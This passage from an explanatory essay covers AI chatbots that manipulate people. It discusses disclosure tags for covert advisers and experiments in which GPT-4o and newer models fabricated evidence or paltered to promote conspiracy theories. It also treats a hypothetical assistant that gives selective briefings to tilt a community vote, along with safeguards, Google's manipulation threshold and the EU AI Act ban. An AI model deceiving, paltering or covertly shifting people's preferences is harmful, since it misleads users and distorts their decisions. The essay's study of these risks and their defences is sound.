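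The disclosures may have worked better than general warnings because they pointed to a specific phrase and motive. The kind of influence also differed. The chatbots that argued about conspiracy theories relied on facts, which can still convince a forewarned reader, whereas flattery loses much of its force once someone points it out. Disclosing the motive also lets the user allow for the bias, as the treasurer could when she knew her adviser was biased.

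The study did not include an honest adviser, so it can't show whether people were rejecting manipulation or any advice with a tag. It also tested the notice, tags, explanations and summary together in a single session, so it can't show which of them had an effect or whether people would start to ignore the tags after a month.

The largest obstacle to using the interface is that its tags came from the chatbot's own plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately (0.35 to 0.49, where 1 is perfect). A language model given the same job hardly agreed with them (0.01 to 0.11). Outsiders therefore can't yet reliably tag somebody else's chatbot. The company that runs the chatbot might be able to, but a company that profits from a hidden aim has no reason to reveal it.

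Knowing about the manipulation also didn't make most people confront it. Smith and colleagues classified the 1,927 messages sent by participants who received the disclosures. About 40% showed no resistance, 28% disputed the substance of the advice, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives. People who pushed back more tended to be swayed less, though they may have been harder to persuade to begin with. The researchers worry that an interface with these disclosures could become a "protective honeypot", which warns people but also reassures them that it is safe to keep talking. They couldn't test this because every participant had to send at least seven messages.

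### Holding the model to accurate claims

Costello and colleagues restricted the AI adviser instead of warning the listener. In one experiment, ordinary GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about, and was allowed to invent evidence. In another, they instructed it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments", and a second AI system with internet access then checked its claims.

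| What GPT-4o could say | Arguing for the conspiracy: change in belief | False claims | Arguing against it: change in belief | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything, including inventions | +11.9 points | 22.8% | −12.9 points | 4.5% |
| Accurate claims only | +4.6 points | 5.9% | −11.0 points | 4.0% |

The two rows come from separately recruited groups, which makes the comparison less secure than one between randomly assigned groups. Still, the instruction cut the effect of arguing for the conspiracy by almost two thirds and barely changed the effect of arguing against it. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model was meant to promote the conspiracy but didn't, often arguing against it as it set out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model still raised belief, but only about 64% as much as the unrestricted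 version had.

An accuracy rule can't do much more than this, because people can draw a false conclusion from true statements. In the quarter of conversations where the unrestricted GPT-4o was most accurate, Costello and colleagues found that arguing for the conspiracy still raised belief by 11.5 points. This is paltering, the use of true statements to mislead, and a fact-checker who examines one claim at a time will miss it. The assistant also paltered when it showed Resident 40 only the report about the leak. To prevent this, a rule would have to cover the whole impression a person is left with, which is far harder to check. It would also do nothing about the assistant's talk of handsome halls, which contains hardly any claims.

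Correcting the deception afterward worked well. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards argued for the conspiracy theory and raised belief in it by 13.6 points. In a second conversation, the model admitted the deception and rebutted each false claim, which lowered belief by 19.2 points, to well below where it had started. With ordinary GPT-4o, belief also ended up below its starting point.

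These conditions were ideal for a correction, because it came immediately, reached the same people, and came from a corrector who knew which claims were false. Outside a laboratory, few people who have talked to a misleading chatbot will hear from somebody who has read the conversation. If the first adviser had misled people only by leaving out facts, there would also be no false claim to rebut, and the corrector would have to supply the missing facts.

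An accuracy instruction is also useless if the person writing the instructions wants to mislead, so the restriction has to come from the developer. GPT-4o's safeguards didn't provide that restriction, since the ordinary model promoted conspiracies as readily as the version without safeguards. The fourth experiment gave four newer models permission to invent evidence, and they behaved very differently.

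| Model told to argue for the conspiracy | How often it tried | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 points |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy it had been told to promote. Newer models have replaced all four models in the comparison, but the contrast shows that a capable model can resist this kind of misuse and that developers can release capable models without this resistance.

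In the same experiment, people's own caution offered some protection. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Arguments against the conspiracy cut the share who would post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most 9 points, even though private beliefs had moved about as far in both directions. People may hesitate to put their names to a claim they have just come to believe, but that would not hold them back in a secret ballot.

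### Safeguards for the vote itself

A community can also change how it consults people. Models of voting and persuasion, and experiments run for other purposes, give reasons to try the safeguards in the next table, but they don't measure the safeguards' effects in real votes.

| Safeguard | Lying to the rule | Selective telling | Changed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record opinions before anyone talks to the AI | No help, and can reward lying | Reveals that answers moved | Reveals that answers moved |
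| Give everyone the same messages | No help | Prevents private contradictions | Little help |
| Publish what the AI told people | Can make lying easier | Exposes omissions | Lets others see how it happened |
| Give opposing advocates equal access | No help | Strong help if claims are checkable | Uncertain |
| Survey people who never talked to the AI | No help | Estimates the effect | Estimates the effect |

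If the residents write down their figures before the assistant speaks to anyone, they can see afterwards that Resident 50 changed hers from 50 to 60. That gives the community a reason to ask why she changed it and which figure should count, though the record doesn't show either.

Automatically restoring the old result after a suspicious change can give people a reason to lie, which the plain median never does. Suppose the residents keep the recorded median of 50 whenever the new median is more than 5 points away from it. Resident 50 now wants 54 and nobody else has changed, so honest answers give a median of 54, and that result stands. But Resident 40 prefers 50 to 54. If she answers 100, the median jumps to 60, which triggers the safeguard, and the community keeps 50. The record is therefore safer as evidence for people to discuss than as a fallback.

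**The same messages for everyone.** The prosecutor won fewer convictions when all the judges saw the same message, so uniform messages limit a sender who would tell different people different things. They don't stop a sender like the contractor, who needed only one truthful public announcement. A common message can also shift tastes. If it makes every resident want to spend 3 points more, both the median and the average rise by 3 points.

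The rule also has a drawback, because residents may want to ask the assistant their own questions. A more practical version would send every resident the same documents and allow private questions about them. In the largest study of political persuasion, tailoring made messages only slightly more persuasive, so an assistant under this rule could still persuade residents.

**Public logs.** If Resident 40 could read what the assistant told her neighbours, she might learn that a second engineer had found the roof sound. In the courtroom, one such leak among three judges wiped out everything the prosecutor had gained from private messages. But a log covers only what the assistant sent, so it would look complete even if the assistant had shown the second report to nobody. The community also needs a list of every document the assistant holds, ideally from someone other than its operator.

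Publishing full transcripts would reveal private matters and discourage people from asking awkward questions. It would also show how each resident was leaning, which would help anyone who wanted to vote strategically and let the operator see whose preferred outcome was in the middle. Publishing only the assistant's sources and its side of the conversations, without names, avoids much of this, though in a group of nine, people may still guess who asked what.

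**Opposing advocates.** When senders had directly opposed interests, could order tests, and had to report the results in full, the judge learned the truth. A community could copy this by having one assistant argue for more spending and another for less, with the same files and the same access to residents. This is more plausible because Deliberative Polls, which also use competing experts, generally left participants' preferences easier to combine, and because the corrections in the conspiracy experiments show that a second AI can undo a first one's false claims. That second AI, however, was not a rival with its own interests.

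Equal access should probably include equal limits on length. The AI that beat elite debaters lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, so an advocate who can write five times as much may win by saying more. Rival advocates help less with preferences, because they can check each other's claims about the roof but can't prove how proud people ought to be of their hall.

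**An independent sample.** The organisers of a larger vote could withhold the assistant from a random sample of people and compare their answers with everyone else's. The sample has to be random because people who choose to avoid an AI consultation may differ from those who take part. Participants would also need to agree not to discuss the assistant's messages with people who hadn't seen them.

With 1,000 people in each group and a yes-or-no question, the margin of error on the difference between groups is up to about 4.4 percentage points, so a ten-point shift would be noticeable but a one-point shift would not. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 19,000 people in each group. A clear difference would give the community a reason to look at the logs, but it wouldn't prove manipulation, since a good briefing changes answers too.

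### When would a developer hold a model back?

Researchers have reduced induced preference shifts in simulated recommender systems by penalising them during training, but large developers mostly base their public commitments on capability thresholds. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm if the company did nothing to prevent it. In September 2025, Flynn, King and Dragan announced one for harmful manipulation in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm beyond what would happen without generative AI. Google describes the threshold as exploratory.

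Google tests each new model before its first release and sets an alert threshold below the critical level to get early warning. A model that triggers the alert gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If it reaches the critical level, Google must develop safeguards, such as further safety training, monitoring and account checks. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, which an internal body must accept before any wide release. Google recommends securing the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) against insiders and well-resourced criminals, but not at the higher levels it recommends for models that speed up AI research. It reasons that manipulation causes harm more slowly and that society can defend itself.

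These rules leave a lot of discretion. The threshold gives no figure for a "substantial" change. When Google judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it can consider whether other public models are similarly capable and have few protections, since releasing one more would add little danger. That is sensible for a single decision, but if every company reasons this way, one careless release makes later releases easier to justify.

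The framework also covers manipulation only as misuse by outsiders, so it doesn't address a model that learns to change preferences because users reward it. In April 2026, Google added lower "tracked" levels to catch less severe harm for some other risks, but not for manipulation.

King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google uses the methods of its nine studies to test models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and plans to extend them to audio, video, images and AI agents that act on a user's behalf. She cautions that behaviour in a laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. The studies, which used invented funds and bonuses of a few pounds, are far removed from the severe harm that the threshold concerns. They can show that one model is more manipulative than another, but someone still has to judge how a changed answer about a fictional fund relates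 to severe harm.

OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasiveness in 2025 from the risks that its own framework requires it to evaluate in new models, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*. There is a reasonable argument for handling persuasion outside such a framework, because its effects depend heavily on who uses a model and for how long. The eight-week field experiment found very little effect when users raised the subject themselves. Monitoring real use might therefore reveal more than a test before release. But monitoring finds problems only after a model has reached people, and monitoring that relies on complaints would miss anyone who is happy with her new preferences.

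Help Net Security reports that, in the European Commission's view, European law requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address several risks of large-scale harm, including harmful manipulation. A voluntary code of practice gives companies a way to show that they comply with the rules for such models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the code's signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign, but the legal duties apply to both.

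### What the European ban prohibits

The EU AI Act also bans some manipulation, whatever the size of the model. Article 5(1)(a), reproduced in INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices*, covers AI systems that use techniques people can't consciously perceive, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must aim to distort behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have.

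*Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, stresses that a case fails unless every condition is met. The last condition is that the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions in particular sufficiently important damage to physical or psychological health or to financial interests.

The article therefore combines several of the tests for manipulation: faulty reasoning, a comparison with what the person would otherwise have done, and harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even if nobody meant to manipulate, because the effect is enough. A chatbot that learned from users' ratings to encourage drug use could fall under the ban, even if its developer only wanted satisfied users.

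The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* say, for example, that the provider of a general-purpose chatbot should take proportionate steps before release to prevent manipulation that causes significant harm to users or other people. These steps include safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use and user control. The guidelines also say that regulators should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are the highest in the Act, at up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

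The covert adviser that steered people towards a worse fitness tracker shows how the conditions work. It used fabricated information, hid its aim, and led many people to choose something they probably wouldn't have chosen with the neutral adviser. But buying one bad, cheap gadget may not be a significant harm. The same tactics would be much more likely to cause significant harm if the adviser sold pensions.

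In the hall example, the assistant probably wouldn't break the ban. A regulator might call the one-sided briefing about the roof deceptive, but the budget rose by only 2.2 points under averaging, which would cost each resident little. The harm to Residents 10 to 40 could count, since the guidelines include harm to people other than the user, but paying slightly more for a hall is much less serious than damage to somebody's health or finances. The preference shift is an even weaker case. Resident 50 knew every fact about the hall, so it is hard to say that weeks of friendly talk impaired her ability to make an informed decision.

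### Small influence on millions of people

The ban is just as hard to apply to mass persuasion. In the earlier example, a chatbot wins a policy 100,000 extra supporters by making each of its ten million users one percentage point more likely to support it. The article mentions distorting the behaviour of a *group*, so a regulator could try to treat the users together. Investigators could then show statistically that the group decided differently, although they couldn't name a single person whose decision changed. They would also have to show that the chatbot used a manipulative technique and appreciably impaired people's judgement. A chatbot that chose its true facts carefully might do neither in any one conversation. Even if the policy passed because of the chatbot, the harm would be to the fairness of the decision, which is unlike the examples in the preamble. Such a case would be harder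 still if courts follow the Commission's narrow reading.

The duty on providers of advanced models is a better fit, because it concerns risks of large-scale harm and doesn't require an identifiable victim. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it by investigating and fining providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. Some covered safety, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release, and others covered copyright and training data. The article describes these requests as preliminary and doesn't mention any case about manipulation.

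The ban took effect earlier, on 2 February 2025, and its penalties followed on 2 August 2025, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*. National authorities enforce it for most AI systems, while the AI Office handles systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Anyone can complain, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes new tools for complaints and whistleblowers. Complaints can help someone who lost money to a deceptive adviser, but they are a poor way to find a one-point shift, which no user can notice from her own conversations. A company that runs a chatbot could find it by changing the model for a random group of users and comparing their later answers with everyone else's, so the questions about monitoring after release may matter more for mass persuasion than the ban does.
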